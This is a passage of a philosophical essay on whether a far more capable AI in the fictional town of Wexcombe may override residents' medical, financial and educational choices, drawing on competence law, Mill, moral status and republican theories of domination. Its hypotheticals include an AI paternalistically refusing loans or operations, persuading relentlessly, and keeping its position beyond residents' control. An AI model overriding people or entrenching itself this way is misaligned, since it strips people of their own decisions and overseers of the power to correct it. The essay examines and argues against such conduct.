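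The experiments suggest two precautions. The AI could explain the implant at human speed and length, since those limits removed AI's advantage over debaters on policy questions. Ruth could also wait. Only about a seventh of the AI's effect on people's attitudes lasted, so if she still wants the implant after several months without hearing more arguments for it, her agreement is better evidence of what she thinks. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and the AI in Wexcombe has reason to talk to Ruth every day, so it would have to stop promoting the implant while she decides. She would also have to wait before the operation, because afterwards the implant itself may make her approve.

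## Whether greater ability justifies paternalism

While Ruth waits, the AI knows more than she does about implants, loans and almost everything else she has to decide. Her right to refuse depends on her competence to decide. If she counted as incompetent merely because the AI is much abler, her refusal would no longer be binding, and the AI could treat her as a guardian treats a ward. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that ordinary people could similarly come to count as incompetent if most others enhanced their minds.

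### The farm and the city

Courts and families often take decisions about money, marriage or medical care away from people with mild intellectual disabilities, for their own protection. In 1979 Wikler asked why, if people of average intelligence may do this to the less intelligent, the very intelligent may not do it to people of average intelligence. One answer is that ordinary life demands a certain amount of intelligence, and having more makes little difference to whether someone can manage. But that amount depends on how a society organises its affairs.

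Wikler applied this idea to enhancement in a 2009 book chapter. In *Future Incompetence*, Hanson (2009), an economist with a chapter in the same book, quotes Wikler's main example. Some people with mild disabilities don't seem slow to themselves while they live on a farm, or at least on certain farms, but they do as soon as they move to a city. Their minds are the same in both places. The city's leases, timetables and bills suit the abler majority, and people who coped well on the farm now need supervision. Wikler's argument runs roughly as follows:

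1. People may restrict the liberty of someone who is incompetent, to protect her from serious or irreversible harm.
2. Whether she is competent depends on what her surroundings demand of her.
3. The abler majority may arrange those surroundings to suit itself, even if less able people can then no longer cope.
4. If most people had enhanced minds, they would arrange the world to suit themselves, and unenhanced people could no longer cope.
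5. So the enhanced majority could rightly restrict the liberty of everyone else, for their protection.

Asked whether the enhanced would be within their rights to treat us paternalistically, Wikler answers, "In a word: yes." He says a humane government leaves people as much free choice as their safety allows, and the enhanced could do the same for us. The first three steps of his argument are easier to dispute than the fourth, which is a prediction similar to the earlier illustration in which ordinary life came to demand more than an unaugmented person could do.

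### Restricting people who can't manage

Most legal systems accept the first premise, though not all in the same form. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating a person as competent in everything or in nothing. It argues that limited guardianship laws give people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. Under such a law, Ruth might need somebody's approval to sign a contract written for augmented traders, but she would keep her vote and her say over her own body. Wikler's conclusion would then be much less alarming, because the enhanced could step in only where an unenhanced person couldn't cope.

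The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, giving disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this to mean that governments must stop letting guardians decide for disabled people and must support them in deciding for themselves. Peru in 2018 and Spain in 2021 replaced most guardianship of disabled adults with systems of support. Many other governments have kept guardianship, and the committee's interpretation is hard to apply to someone who can't express any preference. But it seems right for the people Wikler had in mind, who can say what they want and often need only an explanation. If so, the AI would have to provide Ruth with an adviser before anyone could consider giving her a guardian.

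### Relative to the decision or to other people

The second premise is ambiguous. Competence might be relative to the decision a person faces, or to how clever everyone else is.

Doctors in the United States commonly judge competence using what *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) calls the "four abilities" model. A competent patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her own situation and reason about her options. Bromwich and Millum describe Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia and could join a trial that would add an experimental drug to his normal treatment. The trial tests how toxic the drug is, but he believes the drug will cure him, however often the staff explain the trial's purpose. It seems reasonable not to let him decide about the trial. But he has given blood for years and understands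 that the needle goes into his arm and that the blood goes to other patients, so it would be odd to stop him from donating.

Medhi's competence varies with the decision, as Wikler would expect, but it doesn't depend on how well his nurse reasons. Other people's enhancement therefore matters only if it makes a person's decisions harder. The implants in the next town might lead to contracts that Ruth can't follow, but they don't make it harder for Edda to understand that she will probably die without her operation. Unaugmented people could remain competent to refuse surgery long after they could no longer understand a bank's terms.

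Gentzel relies on a threshold of this sort in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), a direct reply to Wikler. Gentzel argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to cognitively normal ones. This argument requires the threshold to stay fixed when other people rise further above it. There is a decent reason to think it does. A person's choice settles matters about her own life because she cares about some things more than others and can answer for what she does, and she doesn't lose either ability when somebody cleverer arrives.

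Normal people may have put the threshold just below themselves because it suits them. Bromwich and Millum offer a way to check this by asking which abilities the rights of competent people require. They think most writers wrongly assume that one set of abilities supports two different rights. One is the power to change what others may do to you, for example by consenting. The other is a claim that others not interfere with your decisions for your own good.

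Their main case is Donna Rayhons, who had severe Alzheimer's disease and lived in a nursing home in Iowa. Her husband Henry said that she enjoyed sex with him and sometimes asked for it. A doctor decided that she could no longer consent, and the state later prosecuted Henry for sexual abuse. He was acquitted because the prosecution couldn't prove that they had had sex. On a demanding view of competence, Donna's wishes gave Henry no permission. On a liberal view, such as one the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska suggests, anyone who can still value things may decide for herself. For Jaworska, people value something if they think they are right to want it, getting it affects their self-worth, and it matters to them for more than the experience it gives. The liberal view would protect Donna's choice, but it would also let Medhi join the drug trial.

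Bromwich and Millum propose that the power to consent requires only the capacity to value, while the claim against paternalism requires the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions, which takes much more cognitive ability. If Donna could still value things, she could give Henry valid consent, provided it met the other usual conditions. But if she could no longer be responsible for her actions, her carers would still have a duty to ask whether sex was good for her overall.

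On this account, ordinary adults have both rights. Ruth values her bakery and can take responsibility for it, even though the AI could run it better. The account is less reassuring about decisions that almost nobody could follow, such as a choice between two pensions with ten thousand linked clauses. Ruth probably could not be responsible for that choice in any serious sense. But she would still know what she wanted the money for, and anyone who chose for her could use that as a guide.

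Other bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, use a sliding scale, on which riskier decisions require more competence. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, argues against such scales. A sliding scale would be especially dangerous if a very good forecaster used it. Suppose a decision requires 60 points of ability plus half a point for each percentage point of risk, and Ruth has 100. A neighbour who thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her house would require 70 points and find her competent. The AI puts the chance at 90%, so it would require 105 points and find her incompetent, although Ruth and her shop are the same in both cases. It makes sense to check her understanding more carefully when more is at stake. But if the size of the risk is a reason to stop her, the AI should say so rather than call her incompetent.

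### Who makes the world difficult

A fixed standard of competence doesn't help much if the world keeps getting harder to live in. The driver keeps her licence even though hawks see better than she does, but she will have to stop driving if the authorities shrink the road signs to suit augmented eyes. Wikler's third premise would permit this change, since he denies that people have a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented.

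He is probably right. A city needs some complicated rules, and banning every rule that the least able resident couldn't follow would hurt everyone, including her. Inglese and Lavazza observe that advanced societies seem to require increasing cognitive ability, partly to deal with global emergencies such as climate change. If a power grid needs complicated rules to keep running, an unaugmented customer can't reasonably demand simpler ones.

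But that doesn't entitle the majority to arrange things however it likes and then treat the people it has excluded as incompetent. Someone who designs a town hall with stairs and no ramp can't use a wheelchair user's absence from meetings to justify managing her affairs. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, sensibly forbids treating a person as unable to make a decision just because the decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help her make it. Many steps are practicable for an AI that can easily write a simple version of any contract. So the more capable party should first show that the complexity achieves something worthwhile, and then that it has tried to make the result usable.

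The third premise also supports the AI in Wexcombe less than it would support augmented humans, because it is about majorities. Nobody in the town has an implant, and most people there are like Edda and Ruth. If majorities may arrange the world to suit themselves, the AI should design its forms for them.

Some demands on people rise without anyone designing them. *Moral enhancement and those left behind* argues that if many people enhanced themselves morally, the standards for praise and blame would rise, and the unenhanced would find it much harder to avoid deserving blame. If nearly everyone remembered every promise, someone who forgot one a year would seem careless. No simple accommodation, like a ramp for wheelchair users, would solve this. Still, people who deserve more blame than their neighbours don't lose the right to run their own lives, so this effect doesn't by itself support Wikler's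 conclusion.

### Would the paternalists accept it themselves?

Hanson uses Wikler's conclusion to ask whether paternalists who think their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives would accept being ruled by future people whose minds were far superior to theirs.

Those who think greater ability justifies paternalism could accept enhanced guardians over themselves, as Wikler does. He asks whether we would have a good reason to object or would object only because we would now be the wards. His position is at least consistent, but the same principle would apply to every later generation with greater abilities. If there were ten levels of ability and each level could rule the ones below it, the guardians on eight of them would also be wards. Only people at the top level would govern themselves, and nobody could correct them.

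Paternalists could also say no, because they restrict only people below a fixed threshold. They would then have to give up the claim that having a superior mind justifies restricting others. A psychiatrist may detain a patient because the patient can't understand his situation, whether or not the psychiatrist is cleverer. The weaker party's inability justifies the restriction, and the size of the gap between the two is irrelevant. This seems to me the better answer, though it means that some paternalism people now accept, such as a brilliant official overruling an average citizen about her own pension, is less well justified than it appears.

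Hanson's question also draws attention to the guardians, who can make mistakes. Suppose the AI turns down 200 loans because it thinks each shop has a 95% chance of failing. If it is right, about ten of those shops would have succeeded. If the true chance is 80%, about forty would have. Nobody in Wexcombe will find out which estimate is correct, because none of the shops will open. A guardian that overrides people loses much of the evidence that could show it was wrong, while one that only warns them can compare its forecasts with what happens.

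Guardians also have interests. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that enhancement could make people better citizens, for instance by making them more tolerant. But they take seriously the worry that unequal access could produce an elite that used its great political skill for its own ends. An AI guardian might not want money, but it could have reason to keep its position, and residents it had declared incompetent would struggle to replace it. The article on limited guardianship rejects a proposal to rely on special formal advocates for people who can't act for themselves, and recommends that parents, professionals and legal advocates share the decisions. Sharing decisions would also help in Wexcombe, where the AI is the doctor, the teacher and the lender. This still leaves a question about domination, which is whether anyone should have such power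 even if they never misuse it.

### When a yes counts and a no doesn't

Tomas, at fourteen, is a harder case than Ruth, because the law already treats people of his age in a way that looks inconsistent.

In England and Wales, children under sixteen can consent to medical treatment if they fully understand what it involves, and the law presumes that sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can consent. But if they refuse, their parents or a court can consent in their place, which allows the doctor to treat them. In a 1992 case, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to move a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia to a specialist unit against her will. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, from the patient, her parents or the court. A judge confirmed in 2021 that this is still the law.

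This makes sense as a rule for doctors, but it is odd as an account of competence. If a girl understands a treatment well enough to accept it, she presumably understands it well enough to turn it down. The sliding scale would explain the difference, since refusing is often riskier, but it has the problem already described. The philosopher Neil Manson defends the doctrine as "transitional paternalism". He argues that:

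1. We rightly restrict adolescents in areas where the harm is unlikely to kill them.
2. If so, we shouldn't reject restrictions where serious harm is clear and imminent.
3. So we shouldn't reject restrictions on refusing treatment in such cases.

Manson also thinks it is better to give an adolescent's consent full effect and only consider her refusal than to give neither any force, because she then has at least some control. Critics reply that restrictions on smoking or drinking are aimed at weak will and bad reasoning, whereas a refusal of treatment may come from a settled religious conviction. Adults must wear seatbelts too, but they may still refuse a blood transfusion. Others defend the doctrine without claiming that adolescents are less competent. They think what is good for an adolescent differs from what is good for an adult or a younger child, so protecting her now can matter more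 than following her wishes.

Whichever defence is best, the doctrine permits the AI to do very little. Its defenders have in mind standard treatments that usually work, for patients who would otherwise die or suffer severe harm. Being slow at geometry poses no such danger. If Tomas had appendicitis and refused surgery, his parents or a court could authorise it, but the doctor could not override him alone.

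The doctrine would be a much worse rule for adults facing a persistent agent. Suppose a resident has a 10% chance of agreeing to an implant each time the AI asks. If a yes is final and the AI asks again after each no, the chance that she agrees within twenty requests is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Reversing the rule would make more sense for augmentation. Someone who refuses an implant can usually get one later, but someone who accepts may not be able to go back. So the AI should accept a refusal unless the resident herself reopens the question, and should give her time to withdraw her consent before acting on it.

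### Mill and despotism for improvement

Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in John Stuart Mill's work, one from utility and one from the value of free choice. The utilitarian argument is roughly that people usually know and care more about their own interests than anyone else does. Dworkin points out that this can establish only a presumption against interfering, not a complete ban. The AI in Wexcombe could often rebut that presumption, so the case against paternalism there rests mainly on the argument from free choice.

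In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty, along with whole peoples in what he called "backward states of society". He wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. In his view, liberty applies only once people are "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". This is a difficult case for any theory that values development, because Mill used people's development as the reason to ignore their refusal.

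Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, from 1823 to 1858, so he wasn't writing as a neutral observer. He defended its record when Parliament took over its powers. An Act of 1833 had guaranteed the Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian revenue. In 1892 voters in a London constituency elected Dadabhai Naoroji, a scholar and businessman from Bombay, to the House of Commons. He could help govern Britain, but India had no elected parliament in which he could do the same.

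The same reasoning continued after Mill's death. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", because their peoples supposedly couldn't yet cope with "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". This closely resembles Wikler's farm and city. The advanced nations had done much to create those conditions, and they also decided when those peoples were ready. South Africa took charge of South West Africa in 1920 and later imposed apartheid there. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", but South Africa didn't leave until the country became independent as Namibia in 1990.

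Even if we accept Mill's exception, it doesn't cover the people of Wexcombe. His test is whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and the residents plainly can, at least with each other. A defender of AI guardianship could reply that the colonial powers were wrong about the facts, because Indians were as intelligent as the British, whereas the AI really is far more capable than the residents. That difference is real, but Mill's test doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

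Mill required that despotism actually improve people, but in practice the despot judged whether it had. A town that wanted to keep this condition would need someone other than the AI to assess the results, and a date on which the AI's authority would end unless the residents renewed it.

### Whether abler beings would count for more

Who gets to decide is a separate question from moral status, which is how much a being counts for its own sake. A newborn baby has no competence, but most people think it is as wrong to kill her as to kill an adult. An AI might therefore accept that Edda is fully competent and still think it counts for more than she does.

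In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than ordinary persons. He takes a person to be someone who can reason about what to do and hold themselves and others to account. Once someone can do this, doing it better doesn't raise their status, just as people who reason well don't now count for more than people who reason badly. On this view, an enhanced person would have the same moral status as any other person.

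McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, agrees that more of the same abilities probably wouldn't raise anyone's status, but he thinks an enhanced mind might have new ones. He finds the idea that there is only one threshold for moral status, and that we are all above it, "too congenial to be true". Self-consciousness seems to have emerged from abilities that animals already had, and something equally important might emerge from ours. For example, "supra-persons" might experience another being's feelings directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

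McMahan gives some figures to show what a higher status might mean. Suppose that people may kill one innocent person if it is the only way to stop others from murdering about 1,000. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 950 or 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. McMahan offers these figures as possibilities and says they prove nothing. They also change little, since even on these figures it would not be permissible to kill Edda to save five hundred supra-persons.

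Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), is more pessimistic. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which more ability never affects status, from a weak one, above which only a large increase does. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but moves the best ones up to the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans could have equal status and a much abler being could still have a higher one. Agar argues that we couldn't describe the kind of thinking that gave it this status, because anyone who really understood that thinking could do it, at least badly, and would then have the higher status too.

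Agar concludes that we should defer to sincere, cognitively superior beings on whether they have a higher status, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. I don't think the comparison works, because we can check the mathematical result ourselves. If x is 0.999 recurring, then 10x is 9.999 recurring, so 9x is 9 and x is 1. Nobody could check a claim to higher status in this way, and the being that made it would benefit if we believed it. Agar's argument applies only to sincere beings, and we would have trouble establishing that a being was sincere.

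Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours. If we could permissibly be sacrificed in medical experiments for their benefit, their existence would harm us. He notes that animals have generally done badly from the arrival of beings with a higher status. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that the new beings would act only in justified ways. Rhesus monkeys might be no worse off for our existence if we treated them as morality requires. Even if ordinary people did lose out, the new beings' lives might be good enough to outweigh the loss. Douglas doubts that it would be wrong to add persons to a world containing only animals, even though this would make the animals' lives worse. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement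 and supra-personal moral status*, adds that ordinary humans might become less immune to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse.

This is some comfort to an impartial observer, but little to a being of lower moral status, such as a rhesus monkey. It is also far from certain that enhancement would raise a being's moral status. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower it. Buchanan and the others also mostly discuss enhanced humans, and a machine might have no moral status at all.

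A being's higher status would weaken our claims mainly when its interests conflicted with ours. It has no bearing on paternalism, where the AI overrides Edda for her own good. If the AI counted for twice as much as Edda, it might have a stronger claim to a scarce resource they both needed, but it would have no better claim to decide whether she should take her own medicine.

### Informing, warning, delaying and overriding

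Superior knowledge gives the AI some permissions and a few duties. Cholbi (2016) explains in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that reasoning with a person isn't paternalistic, because she still has to judge the reasons for herself. Mill also allowed people to reason with others, persuade them and plead with them. Cholbi also thinks paternalism is worse the more it replaces a person's judgement and the more distrust it shows. Refusing a friend's birthday presents to encourage her to save money is fairly mild. Disabling the pop-up adverts on her computer because they tempt her to overspend goes further.

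Two of his examples apply to the AI. Withholding information from people for their own good is paternalistic even though it leaves them free to act, so the AI shouldn't hide a forecast from Ruth to avoid discouraging her. Bribing people for their own good can also be paternalistic, because the bribe has nothing to do with their own reasons for acting. A cash reward for accepting an implant could therefore be objectionable even if it is an offer rather than a threat.

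| Step | When the AI may take it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Whenever a resident wants to know, or would clearly want to if she knew there was something to ask | It includes facts that count against its own advice |
| Warn | When it expects grave harm | It says so clearly and then stops |
| Delay | When it doubts that she has understood or is choosing freely, or when the choice can't be undone | It sets an end date in advance |
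| Override | When, even with help, she can't make this particular decision, and the harm is grave | Someone independent agrees, and it does as little as it can |

The limit on warnings matters because the AI is so persuasive. If it repeats a warning every morning in whatever words are most likely to sway Ruth, it is no longer leaving the judgement to her. Delay also needs a limit, since an agent that can always find more to explain could postpone a decision forever. Mill's man at the damaged bridge should be free to cross as soon as he has heard about the damage.

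Some philosophers would allow more than this. *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism* argues that one may override even an informed and voluntary choice if seven conditions all hold. It quotes Jonathan Glover's view that stronger pressure is justified if persuasion has failed and the risks are far out of proportion to the benefits. That seems reasonable for seatbelts, which are a minor inconvenience. But in Edda's case, how the risks compare with the benefits depends on how much she minds the operation and what she wants from the years she has left. If the AI uses her values to compare them, it will usually get the answer she has already given, but if it uses its own, Glover's rule would let it operate on anyone whose priorities it found strange enough.

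So the AI may tell Edda her prognosis, check that she has understood it, ask whether pain or depression is affecting her decision, and urge her once to reconsider. Then it has to let her go home, and make her comfortable if she wants that.

Ruth's loan is less clear-cut. Like any lender, the AI may turn her down to avoid losing its own money. If it turns her down to protect her from herself, it is being paternalistic, and she has nowhere else to go because it is the only lender in town. It would be better for the residents to agree in advance that nobody in Wexcombe may offer a home as security for a business loan. Ruth would have had a vote on the rule, and it would apply to all of them, including those whose shops the AI expects to succeed.

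## Whether a benevolent superior still takes away freedom

Suppose the AI in Wexcombe keeps to all these limits. It tells Edda her prognosis and lets her go home, lends to Ruth on terms the town voted for, and leaves Tomas's brain alone. Nobody has interfered with any of them. But the AI could change its policy tonight, and no one in the town could stop it. Philosophers disagree about whether this power alone makes the residents less free.

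### Two ideas of freedom

In the most familiar sense, people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs them. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty. By this standard, an AI that never interferes takes away no freedom, however powerful it is.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived an older idea of freedom, called republican because its supporters trace it to ancient Rome. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) retells its standard example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could at any moment. The slave has a good deal of negative liberty, but republicans think he is unfree because he can do as he likes only as long as his master lets him.

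In Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has

1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

The capacity to interfere is enough for domination, so a master who never uses his power still dominates. Interference has to be more or less deliberate, so a stranger who happens to take your favourite seat on the train doesn't dominate you. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without regard to the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Pettit later wrote of "uncontrolled" interference instead, meaning interference that the person affected doesn't control. If an alcoholic asks a friend to keep the key to her drinks cabinet, the friend acts under her control and doesn't dominate her. The definition concerns particular choices, so a landlord might dominate his tenant in choices about her home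 but not about her religion.

Governments interfere with people all the time, so Pettit has to explain how anyone can be free under one. His test is whether people can effectively contest a decision that doesn't fit their interests or ideas, for instance in court or at an election. By this test, citizens can be free under a tax they could have voted down, but not under a generous dictator whose decisions they can't contest.

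He also proposes an "eyeball test". Free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are rich and others poor, because nobody depends on anyone else's goodwill. The test is useful among humans, who usually know when someone has power over them. It would work badly in Wexcombe, because an AI that was good at putting people at ease could leave the residents feeling like its equals while it ran everything. Whether they can contest its decisions is a better guide to their freedom than how they feel.

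Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, think it can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. Because he has to flatter his master, he can't both speak his mind and keep his privileges, which restricts what he can do. Kramer imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than anyone else in his community, who could easily rule it but hates the idea and goes off to live alone. If there is almost no chance that the giant will change his mind, Kramer thinks his existence hardly reduces his neighbours' freedom. On Pettit's definition of domination, the giant still seems to dominate them, since they have no control over him.

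A friendly superintelligence would be more like the giant than like a slave owner. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI turns against Wexcombe, which is about 5% over fifty years. On Carter and Kramer's view, the residents lose a little freedom, and would lose less if the chance were smaller. On Pettit's view, reducing the chance doesn't make the residents freer, because their control over the AI stays the same.

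### The case against a friendly superintelligence

Sparrow used Pettit's definition in 2023 to argue that making a superintelligence friendly would not solve the main problem with it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want to avoid domination.
3. If we should want to avoid domination, we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.
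4. So we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.

Step 3 has its own support:

5. If we should want to avoid domination, we should hope that there is never anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.

If the argument shows that even the friendliest superintelligence would be bad for us, nobody needs to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to be friendly, provided that the other options are no worse. Luck compares the choice to boarding a plane. People accept a small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release a few days later, they would stay at home without asking about the odds.

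Most of the dispute is about step 6, and Sparrow considers three replies to it.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would still be arbitrary even if it interfered only in our interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It follows from Pettit's view that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when they disagreed. This fits Edda's case well. If the AI sends her home because it judges this best for her, she hasn't decided the matter, even though she got what she wanted.

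The AI might instead ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can often be a tool for people's own ends. But he says a government has to be "hostage to reason" in two ways. It must justify itself to its citizens, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, the AI could consult the residents of Wexcombe every week and they would still have no way to enforce their answer.

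Engineers might instead build an AI that never wants to act against us. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits. He replies that such a machine still *could* harm us if it wanted to, so we would depend on its not wanting to. To preserve our freedom, its design would have to make that desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would count as a real agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous, because the machine's permanent idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

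The point about agency is weak. As Luck notes, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. The point about fixed motives is stronger, though it supports a conclusion Sparrow doesn't draw. If the residents had written the AI's motives themselves and could revise them, the AI would be like the friend with the key to the drinks cabinet. If a company had written them, the company would hold the uncontrolled power, with the AI as its instrument. If nobody could revise them, the residents would live under rules they couldn't contest, even if they had liked those rules at the start. So the residents' freedom depends on who can change the AI's motives, even if those motives are guaranteed to be good.

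Sparrow also describes how people at a superior AI's mercy would try to please it, much as dogs and cats please their owners to be fed, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. Ruth, for example, might decide not to complain about the school in the month before her loan comes up for renewal, although the AI has never punished anyone for complaining. Habits like this could affect her development as well as her freedom. If she chooses her aims partly by guessing what the AI will approve of, they are less her own, even though all her options remain open.

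### If the superior were God

Luck replies by putting God in the place of the AI. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, and may never have intervened in the world.

If a friendly AI would still dominate us, so would a good God. Even if God consulted us before acting, we couldn't overthrow him. Believers regard him as an agent even though he can't want to do wrong. No human could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, to reject one of its premises instead.

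Some people would accept the conclusion. The atheist Thomas Nagel has written that he doesn't want there to be a God, and Guy Kahane has argued that God's existence might reasonably trouble people who value privacy and independence. The comparison also assumes that God's goodness is guaranteed, which we couldn't assume of a machine's. On the account Luck uses, from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, God's goodness follows from his knowing everything and being perfectly free. An AI's builders would claim that it was friendly, but they could be wrong. The people who built a superintelligence would also be placing everyone else under its power, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

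To show which premise we should reject, Luck describes two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops them. The second future is plainly better, even though it is the only one in which humans are dominated.

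Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free rather than maximally free. The right kind of superior would leave us as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right, and it would count our loss of freedom as bad. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Luck supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children. Removing that power would deprive children of intimacy and good care, so the aim should be the least dominating way of raising them that still provides both.

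The two futures support a weaker claim. In the better future, the AI protects the aliens, and even strict opponents of paternalism allow interference to prevent harm to others. The example gives no reason to want an AI with power over Edda's operation, which affects mainly Edda. Luck might say that the power can't be divided, since an agent strong enough to stop a space fleet could certainly operate on Edda. That is probably true, but it makes Edda's domination a regrettable side effect of protecting others, not part of an ideal amount of freedom. Gheaus's argument also relies on children's needs, and Luck accepts that the comparison with children doesn't by itself justify dominating adults.

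Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call the idea of rightful domination by such an AI "highly problematic" if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. Ignorance would be worse because residents who can't tell how the AI reaches its decisions can't distinguish an AI that optimises their freedom from one that has merely behaved well so far. But even a perfect understanding wouldn't make them free if they could do nothing about what they learned.

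Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and claims only that losing our freedom to the right kind of agent wouldn't make that agent's existence bad. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

The numbered argument goes wrong in steps 2 and 5, which treat freedom as if it outweighed everything else. People should want to be healthy, but they don't have to refuse every treatment that weakens them for a while. Someone could also want to be free and still accept some domination in exchange for a cure for cancer. Step 1 can stay as it is, so long as freedom is one good among several. Step 6 is true if a superintelligence could defeat every attempt to limit it, an assumption Sparrow takes from other writers. The argument then supports a more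 modest conclusion, that even a friendly superintelligence would take something important from people, and that whoever builds one should have to show that the benefits are worth the loss. Defenders of negative liberty would consider the loss smaller, but they too should want people to keep some control, because nobody can be certain that an AI will stay friendly.

### Domination by ordinary software

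AI doesn't have to be superintelligent for this problem to arise. Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because adverts for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what an algorithm he can't control might do.

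Another of Hamilton's examples is far more serious. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Executives at a foreign company had to decide whether to block the material, and people in Myanmar had no say. Hamilton mentions research that dispels some of the fears about social media radicalising its users, but he objects to the companies' power whether or not they use it.

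This makes the charge of domination very easy to prove. Hamilton accepts that it also applies to newspapers and television, and if it applies to the man with the ring, it probably applies to most people every day. The philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a related objection against Pettit. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on one person, so if mere capacity is enough, everybody dominates everybody. Pettit can reply that a crowd first has to organise itself, and that domination comes in degrees of intensity and extent. Those replies help distinguish the AI in Wexcombe from a crowd, because the AI needs no one's cooperation and its power covers health, schooling and credit at once.

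Automation might also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and isn't affected by hunger, pride or a bad mood. Ruth might reasonably prefer a fixed formula to a bank manager who dislikes her. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge and be able to challenge the results. Otherwise the algorithm may carry out its makers' wishes. Their claim that an algorithm has no will of its own also wouldn't apply to the AI in Wexcombe, which has goals.

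Hamilton's proposed remedies are explanations of an algorithm's recommendations, an easy way to override the algorithm, and political institutions that can hold its owners to account, including international institutions where the companies are international. He borrows Pettit's idea of "antipower", a power that weaker people can exercise over those who have power over them. Pettit described three ways a society can provide it: protect the weak against the strong, regulate how the strong use their resources, or give the weak resources of their own. All three require someone who is able to do the protecting and regulating.

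### An override that nobody can use

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines that assumption. Political theorists have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. They didn't have to state this because it had always been true. Citizens can follow their rulers' reasons, judge the results and notice abuses of power.

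To test it, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as monitoring a treaty. Other institutions keep all their remaining powers, people can suspend or dismiss the AI, and its mandate ends unless they renew it. The AI also tries in good faith to do its job. Rost applies each of six requirements first to an existing institution and then to this arrangement.

| Requirement | Existing example | Problem with a far abler agent | What it would take to solve |
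|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New theory |
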